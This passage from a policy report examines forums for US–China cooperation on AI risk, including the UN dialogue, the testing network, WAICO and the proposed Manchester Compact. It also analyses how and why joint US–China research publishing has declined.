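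Before the session, organisers had collected over 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the UN will lead on catastrophic risks, because governments control the agenda and most of them want something else from it. Unequal access to computing power helps to explain their preference. The panel's preliminary report attributes about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15 per cent to China, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries.

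The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel's mandate runs until February 2029. The Dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate yet to meet after that.

Biological risks have a much older forum, the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. The United States, China and nearly every other country belong to it, and diplomats meet in Geneva each year to review how members are carrying it out. The treaty has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets. China has continued to call for a binding system. A working group has discussed verification since 2023, but it decides by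 consensus and had not agreed on a package by the end of 2025. The US government objects to the UN's work on AI, but in September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system.

The convention also shows how other disputes can take over a large forum. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, but UN officials said they knew of no such programme. When Russia asked the Security Council that November to investigate, only China voted with it. The dispute would have made it harder for an American biologist to ask a Chinese official about safety in Chinese laboratories.

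### A testing network without China and a Shanghai organisation without the West

Governments that test AI models share their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they founded in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Members dropped the word "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI, the American testing body, hosted the meeting and intended to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026).

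Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, just after completing their first guidance for outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the guidance, which explains how to choose a benchmark, make two evaluations comparable, draw out everything a model can do and log the results. The guidance is public, so Chinese laboratories can follow it, but Chinese testers have no part in writing it and don't see what members choose not to publish. Canada's institute argues, for example, that evaluators should withhold sensitive data on chemical and biological hazards and on ways around a model's safeguards.

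China has begun gathering its own partners for testing. Tanner and colleagues report that at another UN event in Geneva that same July, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and benchmarks. If the two efforts develop separately, American and Chinese tests of the same model could produce results that are not comparable. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices would be one way to prevent this.

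The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese initiative that Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said it had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Public lists account for 37 of them.

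| Grouping | Known members |
|---|---|
| Testing network (10, July 2026) | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| WAICO (38 by China's count, November 2026) | July 16: Algeria, Belarus, Brazil, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Congo, Cuba, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Lesotho, Malaysia, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Zambia. July 30–31: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |

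The names of the first 29 signatories come from Vajiram and Ravi's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, a page for Indian civil service candidates. They match the regional totals in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), which lists ten African and twelve Asian signatories. Of the five founding members of the BRICS group of emerging economies, only India did not join. Kenya is the only country in both groupings, so its officials could in principle tell each group what the other is doing.

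It is too early to say whether WAICO will do much about risk. China was the first to ratify the agreement, in early November, when Guo was still talking about getting the organisation running. He said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. Xi has promised such countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Some of the experts at the Brookings meeting dismissed WAICO as mostly for show. They also said it had few African participants, which is hard to reconcile with the list.

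### What European governments discuss with Beijing

European governments quarrel less with China over chips than the United States does, and they have sometimes found it easier to agree on a text with Beijing. During Xi's state visit to Paris on 6 May 2024, France and China issued a joint declaration on AI and its global governance, supporting safe AI and international cooperation. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva eight days later but issued no joint statement. The declaration was general, but it helped prepare for the Paris summit, whose statement China signed and the United States did not.

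The EU's main channel is the High-Level Digital Dialogue. Its second round took place in Beijing on 18 September 2023, three years after the first. European Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová and Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing discussed AI, industrial data and the safety of goods sold online. The EU side explained the AI law it was then negotiating. The only practical result was a plan on product safety. When EU and Chinese leaders met in July 2025, they issued a joint statement on climate change but none on technology.

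In June 2024 Germany's digital minister signed a memorandum in Beijing on a narrower subject, data transfers between Germany and China. This issue matters more to German carmakers than to people worried about dangerous AI models.

Britain's recent contacts have been at a higher level but have covered much more than technology. Keir Starmer visited Beijing as prime minister in January 2026, and the two countries agreed on visa-free travel and lower tariffs. His successor, Andy Burnham, spoke to Xi by phone in early September. ChinaTechNews' *Xi and Burnham* (2026) mentions technology and finance as fields for cooperation and reports that Burnham raised security, Ukraine, Hong Kong and human rights, but it does not mention AI risks. None of these European talks is known to have produced a way of reporting AI incidents.

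### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to bring the two countries together. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he presented Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement. On 30 November he set out the plan for a "Manchester Compact" and warned that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

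The compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in what AI systems do, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham concedes that designing controls that both Washington and Beijing accept will not be easy, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), which cites The Economist. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, also lists pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable as obstacles.

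Britain has some of the qualifications of a broker. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points to Britain's strong research on AI safety and its channels to both the United States and China. But Britain also coordinates the testing network that has no Chinese member, refused, like the United States, to sign the Paris statement, and has joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. Beijing may reasonably doubt its neutrality. Burnham could address that doubt by inviting Chinese testers to some of the network's technical meetings, if the Americans agreed.

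Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government is putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This is a further weakness, because Britain would be asking other countries to accept independent checks before settling what its own law requires.

### Why Washington and Beijing disagree about the venue

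In late September 2026, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the new dialogue with the United States was enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo replied that China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" and was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. In February, its delegate told the General Assembly that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and stay out of technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

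The American objection is fairly recent. In 2024, under Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and China co-sponsored it. China then put forward a resolution on capacity-building, which the United States co-sponsored. Both passed without a vote.

Each position suits the country that holds it. China often acts with developing countries, which have a large majority in the General Assembly, so it can expect to win votes there. The United States has most of the computing power and would have the most to lose from rules that limited it. Neither government is entirely consistent. China calls the UN the main channel but has founded an organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai, though Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called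 WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals. The United States opposes global rules but got 34 other countries to sign a statement on AI and economic growth in June. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times (2026), suspects that Washington is using the bilateral talks to impose its own rules on other countries. Bessent's remark in May about spreading American practices to the rest of the world fits that suspicion.

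Part of the American case does not depend on self-interest. R. David Edelman of Brookings, who once took part in a UN expert group on cybersecurity, attended a UN conference on AI and security in Geneva in mid-2026, where people proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He told Brookings that international organisations might find it even harder than national governments to keep up with AI. He also noted that "intergovernmental" usually means that companies and campaigners are not invited, a serious gap when companies build the technology. The G7, a club of rich democracies, did include companies in June 2026, when executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined its leaders for lunch, but China is not a member.

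### What does a large forum add to a bilateral one?

A large forum is badly suited to handling emergencies or sharing secrets. No government would describe a weakness in its power grid to 162 other delegations, and a warning that had to pass through all of them would arrive too late. The UN also cannot compel the United States or China to do anything. Chatham House, which supports the Global Dialogue, accepts that the dialogue cannot impose binding limits on either country. Countries can also stay away, as the United States did from the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025.

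A large forum is better at producing common terms. At the Geneva session, Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on shared terminology, comparable categories of risk and compatible ways of reporting incidents. If many countries had already accepted a definition of an incident, negotiators in the US–China channel could start from it, and neither side would have to adopt the other's wording. A large forum also includes other countries that an accident could affect. A line between Washington and Beijing would do little to help a hospital in Kenya if an American AI agent attacked it through servers in Brazil.

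A large forum can also spread what two rivals have already agreed. After Obama and Xi announced their commitment on trade secrets in September 2015, Xi made a similar promise in London in October, and the G20 leaders adopted the principle in Antalya, Turkey, in November, though they created no means of checking who kept it. Experts at the Brookings meeting in July expected a similar pattern with AI. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses a model that anyone can download.

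## How far has research collaboration declined, and in which fields?

Researchers in the United States and China wrote about 61,000 papers together in 2019 and about 55,000 in 2024, the latest year with official figures. Each country is still the other's largest partner. The decline looks modest in American statistics but steep in Chinese ones, because total Chinese output has grown so fast that joint papers fell from about 10 per cent of it in 2017 to about 5 per cent in 2024.

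### The number of joint papers

The longest consistent series comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the statistics office of the US National Science Foundation, which counts papers in Scopus, a commercial database of journals and conference proceedings. According to NCSES's *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field*, 6 per cent of American papers with at least one author abroad had a Chinese co-author in 2003. The share reached 27 per cent in 2019 and fell to 23 per cent by 2023. It was still 23 per cent in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026*.

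| Year | Joint US–China papers | Share of US output | Share of Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 6,000 | 1% | 6% |
| 2011 | 24,000 | 5% | 7% |
| 2017 | 51,000 | 9% | 10% |
| 2019 | 61,000 | 11% | 9% |
| 2021 | 59,000 | 10% | 7% |
| 2023 | 51,000 | 9% | 5% |
| 2024 | 55,000 | 9% | 5% |

The counts for 2023 and 2024 are the number of American international papers (225,565 in 2023 and nearly 240,000 in 2024) multiplied by the Chinese share. The earlier counts are rougher estimates because they start from output figures that split each international paper between countries. This method gives about 57,000 joint papers for 2022, while an earlier edition of the statistics, NCSES's *Publications Output*, implies 58,500, so errors of a few per cent are likely.

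The number of joint papers probably peaked in 2019 or 2020. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks emerging technology, reports that Japanese government analysts found a 5 per cent fall in joint papers in 2021, the first fall in 28 years, while international papers worldwide rose by 7 per cent. The small rise in 2024 is not yet much of a recovery, because American researchers published more with foreign partners generally that year and China's share of those papers hardly changed.

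### Why the counts differ

The share of Chinese papers written jointly with Americans can fall even if no researchers stop working together. Suppose that the United States and China each publish 100,000 papers in a year and that 10,000 of these are joint. Joint papers are then 10 per cent of each country's output. Some years later the United States still publishes 100,000, but China publishes 400,000, and 16,000 are joint. The number of joint papers has risen by 60 per cent, and their share of American output has risen to 16 per cent, but their share of Chinese output has fallen to 4 per cent.

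China's papers with foreign partners rose from roughly 110,000 in 2018 to about 148,000 in 2023, but their share of Chinese output fell from about 27 to 20 per cent. The paper counts come from Clarivate, a database company. Scientific American reports the 2018 count, and Times Higher Education's *Is China turning away from international research collaboration?* (2024) reports the 2023 count.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, tries to be fair to both countries by dividing joint papers by the geometric average of their outputs:

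collaboration intensity = joint papers ÷ √(US output × Chinese output)

In the example above, the average rises from 100,000 to 200,000, so intensity falls from 10 to 8 per cent. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* applies this measure to more than seven million papers on 74 critical technologies. Joint US–China work in these fields peaked in 2019, and its intensity has since drifted back towards its 2005 level.

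ASPI also counts joint papers differently. NCSES uses full counting for collaboration, so any paper with both American and Chinese authors counts as one joint paper. ASPI uses a form of fractional counting that gives a US–China paper less weight when people from other countries also take part. A physics paper with 3,000 authors in forty countries, including the United States and China, therefore counts as one joint paper in NCSES's data and close to zero in ASPI's.

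The choice of measure affects the trend as well as the level, because research teams increasingly include people from three or more countries. Papers from only two countries still make up 61 per cent of American international papers and 72 per cent of Chinese ones, but both shares are falling, according to Clarivate's *Global research collaboration is changing*. If an American and a Chinese laboratory keep writing the same number of papers together but invite a German one to join, ASPI's measure falls and the NCSES count stays the same.

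The measured change also depends on the database. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025) reports that joint articles and reviews in Clarivate data fell by nearly 20 per cent between 2017 and 2024. In the NCSES series, the 2024 figure is higher than the 2017 one. The two series cover different work, since NCSES includes conference papers, which are important in computer science, and leaves out journals without serious peer review. Simon and Wagner also cite the National Science Foundation for a fall from 55,000 joint papers in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022, but the foundation's own tables imply 58,500 for 2022.

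Some joint papers involve less contact between countries than their listed affiliations suggest. Databases assign a paper to countries by the institutions its authors list, so a local project can count as international if one professor has posts in both Shanghai and California. The number of authors who list both an American and a Chinese institution fell by more than 20 per cent between 2019 and 2021, according to Scientific American. Part of the decline in joint papers may therefore come from researchers giving up a second post, or no longer listing it, while the research continues.

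Papers also appear long after the work begins. Simon and Wagner call them a lagging indicator and expect a further decline. Many of the papers from 2024 probably came from partnerships that started in 2021 or 2022, when China's borders were nearly closed. The figures will take years to show whether the official thaw of 2026 has made any difference to researchers.

### Is China just doing more at home?

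Growth in China's domestic research explains much of the fall in the share. NCSES publishes an index that removes this effect by counting only international papers. It divides China's share of American international papers by China's share of all international papers. A value of 1 means that Americans work with Chinese partners as often as expected from the amount of international work China does.

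The index rose from 0.84 in 2003 to an estimated 1.2 in 2016 and 2018, then fell to 1.00 in 2022 and an estimated 0.95 in 2023. American and Chinese researchers used to choose each other about a fifth more often than expected and now do so slightly less often than expected. The estimates for 2016 and 2018 are based on the National Science Board's *International coauthorship of S&E articles with the United States* (2018) and the 2020 edition of the same table, which show that Americans took part in 46 per cent of China's international papers in 2016 and 44 per cent in 2018. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) adjusts for size with a different model and also finds a decline since 2015.

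Chinese scientists now write a larger share of their papers without foreign co-authors, and when they work with foreigners, they choose Americans less often. The first change would have happened to some extent even if the two governments had been on excellent terms. The second is the better measure of how far the two countries have separated, and it is smaller than the halving of the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors suggests.

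### AI, the life sciences, materials and physics

Caroline Wagner of Ohio State University has published two sets of field-by-field results that seem to contradict each other. In the first, she and Denis Simon compared the topics of joint US–China papers over a decade. Papers on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54 per cent, and those on advanced wireless technology fell by about as much. Papers on genetic associations and epidemiology rose by 78 per cent, and those on liver disease by 56 per cent. Simon and Wagner conclude that the two countries are separating mainly in strategically sensitive fields.

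The second study, Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, covers broad fields and finds almost the reverse. China's share of papers with a foreign co-author fell in every field after 2018, but least in computing, materials science, physics and engineering. It fell much further in psychology and in health fields such as nursing and dentistry. Wagner argues that researchers kept the partnerships with the most scientific value, even in sensitive fields, and let weaker ones lapse.

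| Field | China's share of papers with a foreign co-author, after 2018 | US output, 2010–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, including AI | Down 3–6 points | Up 21% |
| Materials science | Down 3–6 points | Down 26% |
| Physics | Down 3–6 points | Down 35% |
| Life sciences | Down 11.5 points in neuroscience | Down 3% in biology, up 23% in health sciences |

Both results can be true, because the second study counts partners from all countries. If a Chinese computer scientist replaces an American co-author with one from Singapore, the collaboration drops out of the first set of figures but still counts in the second. Such replacement appears to be common. In ASPI's data, Americans took part in nearly half of China's international work on critical technologies in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by 2024. Across all science, the American share of China's international papers fell from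 46 per cent in 2016 to about 30 per cent in 2023. The separation is therefore somewhat deeper in sensitive technologies, but it extends well beyond them.

Each study also has weaknesses. The topics in the first are narrow, and researchers move on from old ones, so papers on "neural network applications" could become rarer while AI research grows. Papers on water treatment and urban transport fell by almost half, though neither topic is obviously sensitive for military reasons. The second study measures the fall in percentage points, which makes it look larger in fields that had more foreign co-authors to begin with.

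Wagner found another problem with counting papers by topic. She compared computer science papers by authors in China from 2014–2017 with those from 2019–2023, about 9,000 in all. Words that might attract a security review became rarer in their titles and abstracts, even as they became more common in computer science worldwide. The sample is small and the result is preliminary. If authors are rewording their abstracts, databases that sort papers by their wording will overstate the decline in sensitive topics.

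Collaboration in materials science and physics may have declined for a simpler reason, which is that Chinese researchers have fewer active American colleagues to write with, however willing those colleagues are. American researchers published 35 per cent fewer physics papers in 2023 than in 2010, and 26 per cent fewer in materials science. American semiconductor research has remained international. In 2024, American authors had foreign partners on 53 per cent of their semiconductor papers, compared with 41 per cent of all their papers, though those partners were not necessarily Chinese.

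Collaboration between the two countries has held up best in the life sciences. Joint work grew in genetics, liver disease and single-cell biology, with the last rising by 39 per cent over the decade that Simon and Wagner studied. They point out that Chinese hospitals can supply large numbers of patients and clinical records, while American laboratories bring molecular and computing expertise. This is mildly encouraging for talks on biological risks, but growth across the life sciences doesn't show that virologists who handle dangerous pathogens, as opposed to epidemiologists, have kept in touch.

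Joint AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, according to figures from Stanford University's 2023 AI Index quoted in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). Growth had slowed or stopped by 2021. The 2023 index shows a rise of 2.1 per cent that year, but an earlier Stanford report counted a fall, from above 10,000 papers to about 9,660, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*. Because the two Stanford counts differ on whether the number rose or fell, a change of a few per cent in one year deserves little attention.

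International collaboration on AI research peaked between 2017 and 2021 and split into rival networks from 2022, according to a study of 1.4 million papers by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026). *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* links a fall in the share of machine learning papers with international co-authors between 2020 and 2024 to fewer papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers. International collaboration may have started to decline a year or two later in AI than in science as a whole, and in AI it was probably still declining in 2024.

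### Papers on AI safety

AI safety is the field closest to the subject of the official talks. Bucknall and colleagues counted, year by year, how many AI safety papers by American researchers had co-authors from each foreign country. China overtook Britain for first place in 2017 and was still first in 2022, the last full year they counted. A large majority of the American papers had no foreign co-author.

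This is compatible with the general decline, because a ranking doesn't measure change. China has been the largest foreign partner of American researchers across all science since 2009, and remained so while joint papers fell. It could also lose much of its joint work with them on AI safety and still rank ahead of Britain. The finding is therefore weak evidence of whether these ties are growing or shrinking, and it doesn't cover the years since 2022, when presidents began discussing AI safety.

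It does show that American and Chinese safety researchers were publishing together before their governments first met on AI in Geneva. Few of these papers are likely to involve people who test frontier models inside companies, because those people's work often goes unpublished. A diplomat looking for scientists who have worked with colleagues in the other country would still do well to start with the people who wrote these papers.

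### Students, visitors and conferences

Student exchange has fallen in both directions. In the academic year 2019–20, about 372,000 Chinese students were enrolled in the United States, according to Open Doors, a yearly census by the Institute of International Education. By 2024–25 there were about 266,000, a fall of more than a quarter. Far fewer Americans have studied in China. Open Doors counted about 11,600 there in 2018–19 and fewer than 500 in 2022–23, though China was closed to most foreign students until partway through that year.

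This imbalance existed before relations worsened. It means that many more Chinese scientists know American laboratories first-hand than American scientists know Chinese ones, and it makes the American side more dependent on people born in China for its knowledge of Chinese research. Simon and Wagner report that since 2018 more Chinese students and scholars have returned from the United States than have left for it, reversing a pattern of four decades. Those who return may keep writing papers with their former colleagues, which would hide the effect on collaboration in the publication figures for some years.

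Other figures on the movement of researchers and students cover all nationalities, so they are weaker evidence about China. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, according to a Stanford report described in Fortune (2026). The National Science Board reports that foreign enrolment in science and engineering at American universities fell by 9 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and by 24 per cent among master's students. Because these declines also affect Indians and Europeans, tensions with Beijing cannot be the only cause.

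Conference attendance is harder to measure, since organisers rarely publish it by country in a form that can be compared over time. Conference papers show who did the research, but not who travelled to present it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because some researchers had trouble getting American visas. That suggests an obstacle to meeting in person, but it doesn't show how many Chinese researchers stayed at home. Their number may be the most important missing figure for understanding dialogue, because people often discuss failures over dinner that they would never put in a paper.

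### Why Europe looks different

China's research collaboration with Europe has recovered better than its collaboration with the United States. Clarivate finds that the number of joint papers between China and most Western countries fell between 2021 and 2022. The number has returned to its earlier level with Germany and Britain, but not with the United States. Library Learning Space, summarising the same research, reports that China may soon collaborate more with the EU than with the United States.

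ASPI finds that the intensity of Britain's collaboration with China has levelled off since 2021. This is consistent with the recovery in the number of joint papers, because that number can rise while China's total output grows faster. The recovery is surprising, since British public funding for joint projects fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022. Researchers may be using Chinese funds, or publishing work that older grants paid for. Italy has steadily deepened its scientific ties with China since the early 2010s, as its own research budgets came under pressure.

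China's papers with foreign but no American co-authors rose from roughly 71,000 in 2018 to about 118,000 in 2023, according to NCSES figures. Some of this growth came from Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and other countries outside the West. American researchers have also found other partners. Simon and Wagner count 21 per cent more US–EU papers in 2024 than in 2017, and nearly twice as many US–India papers.

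European scientists therefore still work with the United States and China, and probably more of them than before have colleagues in both countries. Those who have published with laboratories in each could introduce American and Chinese experts to each other, if asked.

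## What caused the decline in collaboration?

American pressure on scientists with ties to China caused part of the decline. Several studies find that after 2018, researchers with US–China partnerships lost funding, citations or co-authors relative to similar researchers whose foreign partners were elsewhere. The pandemic and the growth of Chinese science also reduced joint work, but neither explains well why Chinese researchers turned away from Americans more than from Europeans. China's own restrictions probably contributed too, though their effect is much harder to measure.

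### What the American rules forbid

Since 1985, American policy has left university research largely unrestricted if scientists intend to publish the results. Export controls follow the same principle, so an American generally needs no licence to do such research with a Chinese colleague. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes how the US government has narrowed this freedom over the last five years. Most of the measures work through federal funding, visas or investigations.

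| Measure | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, on which universities have appeared since 2001 | Exporting controlled goods or technology to a listed institution without a licence | Publishing together |
| Wolf Amendment, since 2011 | NASA spending on two-way projects with China, without special clearance | Projects that involve several countries |
| China Initiative, 2018–2022 | Nothing new; prosecutors enforced existing laws | Any lawful collaboration |
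| NIH investigations, since 2018 | Hiding foreign money or posts from the funder | Collaboration that the scientist discloses |
| Visa proclamation, 2020 | Entry for graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military | Undergraduate study |
| Pentagon funding rules, 2025–26 | Pentagon-funded basic research with institutions on its Section 1286 list | Work with other institutions |
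| NSF ban, announced in July 2026 | NSF-funded research with institutions on 12 government lists, or with their employees | Work with other institutions |

The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has renewed every year since 2011, bars NASA from working with China unless it consults the FBI and then certifies to Congress that the project will not leak technology or involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. The amendment also covers the White House science office, which manages the American side of the two countries' science agreement. In 2013 a NASA centre barred Chinese citizens from a conference on distant planets, which the law did not require. The centre backed down after Wolf, the Virginia congressman the amendment is named after, pointed this out in writing.

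The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop economic espionage. Prosecutors brought 77 cases, according to an MIT Technology Review count cited in *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). They usually charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese posts or money on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that investigators openly pursued about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. One of them was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was arrested in January 2021, his laboratory closed, and a year later prosecutors dropped all the charges. The department ended the initiative in early 2022, after scientists and civil rights groups had accused it of ethnic profiling.

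The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began its own investigations in August 2018 by asking universities to look for undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 these involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions. Some lost their grants or their jobs. The Daily Northwestern (2025) reports that about 90 per cent of the cases up to October 2024 concerned China, and that the National Science Foundation (NSF) suspended 24 grants and ended 16 over foreign ties. *Pandora's Box* quotes a later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, who acknowledged that the government's actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

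President Trump's proclamation of May 2020 denies visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The US government has never published a list of these institutions, so applicants cannot check in advance whether the proclamation covers them. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021 that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year.

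### The new rules of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 NIH closed its restricted databases, which hold material such as patients' genetic data, to institutions in China and five other countries. It also stopped American grant holders from passing money to partners in any foreign country, according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The BIOSECURE Act, part of the annual defence law for 2026, bars grant holders from using equipment or services from designated biotechnology companies in federally funded work, but gives grant holders five years to leave existing contracts. The Education Department has opened a new portal where universities must report large foreign gifts and contracts.

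The Pentagon keeps its own list, called the Section 1286 list, of foreign institutions it considers a risk to American research. AAU, an association of research universities, says the defence laws for 2025 and 2026 bar the Pentagon from funding basic research with anyone on it. The list began with military academies and defence laboratories and expanded to civilian universities in 2025, according to Kharon, a company that analyses security risks. At the end of July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two of China's best. The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* puts the total at more than 100 institutions in China, Russia and Iran.

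On 8 July, NSF, which funds most fields outside medicine, had meanwhile announced its own ban in a letter, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. It had previously judged such projects case by case, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. Ohio State University tells its staff that the ban draws on 12 government lists. The leaders of an NSF project may not work on it with a listed institution or its employees. While the grant lasts, they also may not hold a post at such an institution or take its research money. According to University of Rochester guidance, they and their university must certify that they comply. NSF planned to apply the ban from 1 October 2026.

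A new NSF policy bans joint research with listed Chinese institutions on projects that NSF funds. Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, summarising a report in Science, somewhat overstates the ban by describing it as covering work with nearly all Chinese research institutions. Some leading universities were not on the lists. In mid-July DXY, a Chinese platform for doctors, could not find Tsinghua or Peking University listed under its own name. Tsinghua's status matters because several of the unofficial AI dialogues depend on it. A bill, US Congress' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would extend the ban to all federally funded research.

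Chinese commentators object that Washington is using trade lists for a purpose they were not designed for. In *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in the science ministry's newspaper, Hu (2026) points out that the Entity List controls exports and does not stop anyone from publishing a joint paper. Another list only keeps Chinese companies out of the American military's supply chain. The objection to those lists is fair, but Hu does not mention the Section 1286 list, which the Pentagon created specifically for research.

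### What China restricts

China has also made joint research harder. Simon and Wagner argue that both governments now tend to see scientific exchange as a threat to national security.

China's revised counter-espionage law took effect in July 2023. The earlier law dealt mainly with state secrets and intelligence. The new one also covers other documents, data and materials related to national security and interests, but does not define them. A foreign scholar who interviews officials or buys company records therefore cannot be sure that doing so is legal. The law also lets officers search a suspect's phone or computer and stop the suspect from leaving the country.

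China's Data Security Law of 2021 and later rules require anyone sending "important data" abroad to first pass a government security review. Since March 2024 China has exempted data generated in academic cooperation, but only if it contains no important data or personal information. Medical studies, which need patient records, therefore still face obstacles. Foreigners also need official clearance to take part in research on Chinese genetic samples. In April 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut off many foreign universities from its dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks.

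Academics at Chinese state universities generally need their employer's permission to travel abroad, and some must hand in their passports between trips. The limits can be stricter in AI. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of fear that they would reveal secrets. Such advice could keep away the people an American expert on AI accidents would most want to meet.

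Beijing has also retaliated against American listings of Chinese universities. After the Pentagon listed Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, China's commerce ministry put a Polish technical university on its export control list, according to Nanyang Technological University's *US-China technology competition spills over into universities, drawing national security considerations* (2026).

China's data and espionage laws apply to Europeans as well as Americans. They are unlikely to be the main reason for the American decline, because the number of joint papers with Germany and Britain has recovered while the number with the United States has not. The laws may still have reduced collaboration with everyone. They have probably most hindered fieldwork and interviews, which rarely appear in counts of scientific papers.

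### The Science and Technology Agreement

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It was the first major agreement between the two governments. It sets common terms for joint work, such as who owns the results, but does not fund or require any. It became the basis for about 30 protocols between government agencies and 40 further agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024).

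According to CSIS, cooperation between the United States and China produced a long study that helped prevent millions of birth defects, and monitoring that improved the yearly influenza vaccine. Critics argue that China gained more. In 2017 American patent officials found over 400 Chinese patents that came from joint projects and had brought no commercial benefit to the United States. China has also reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed. In 2019 it cut off access to coronavirus research in Wuhan that the United States had helped fund.

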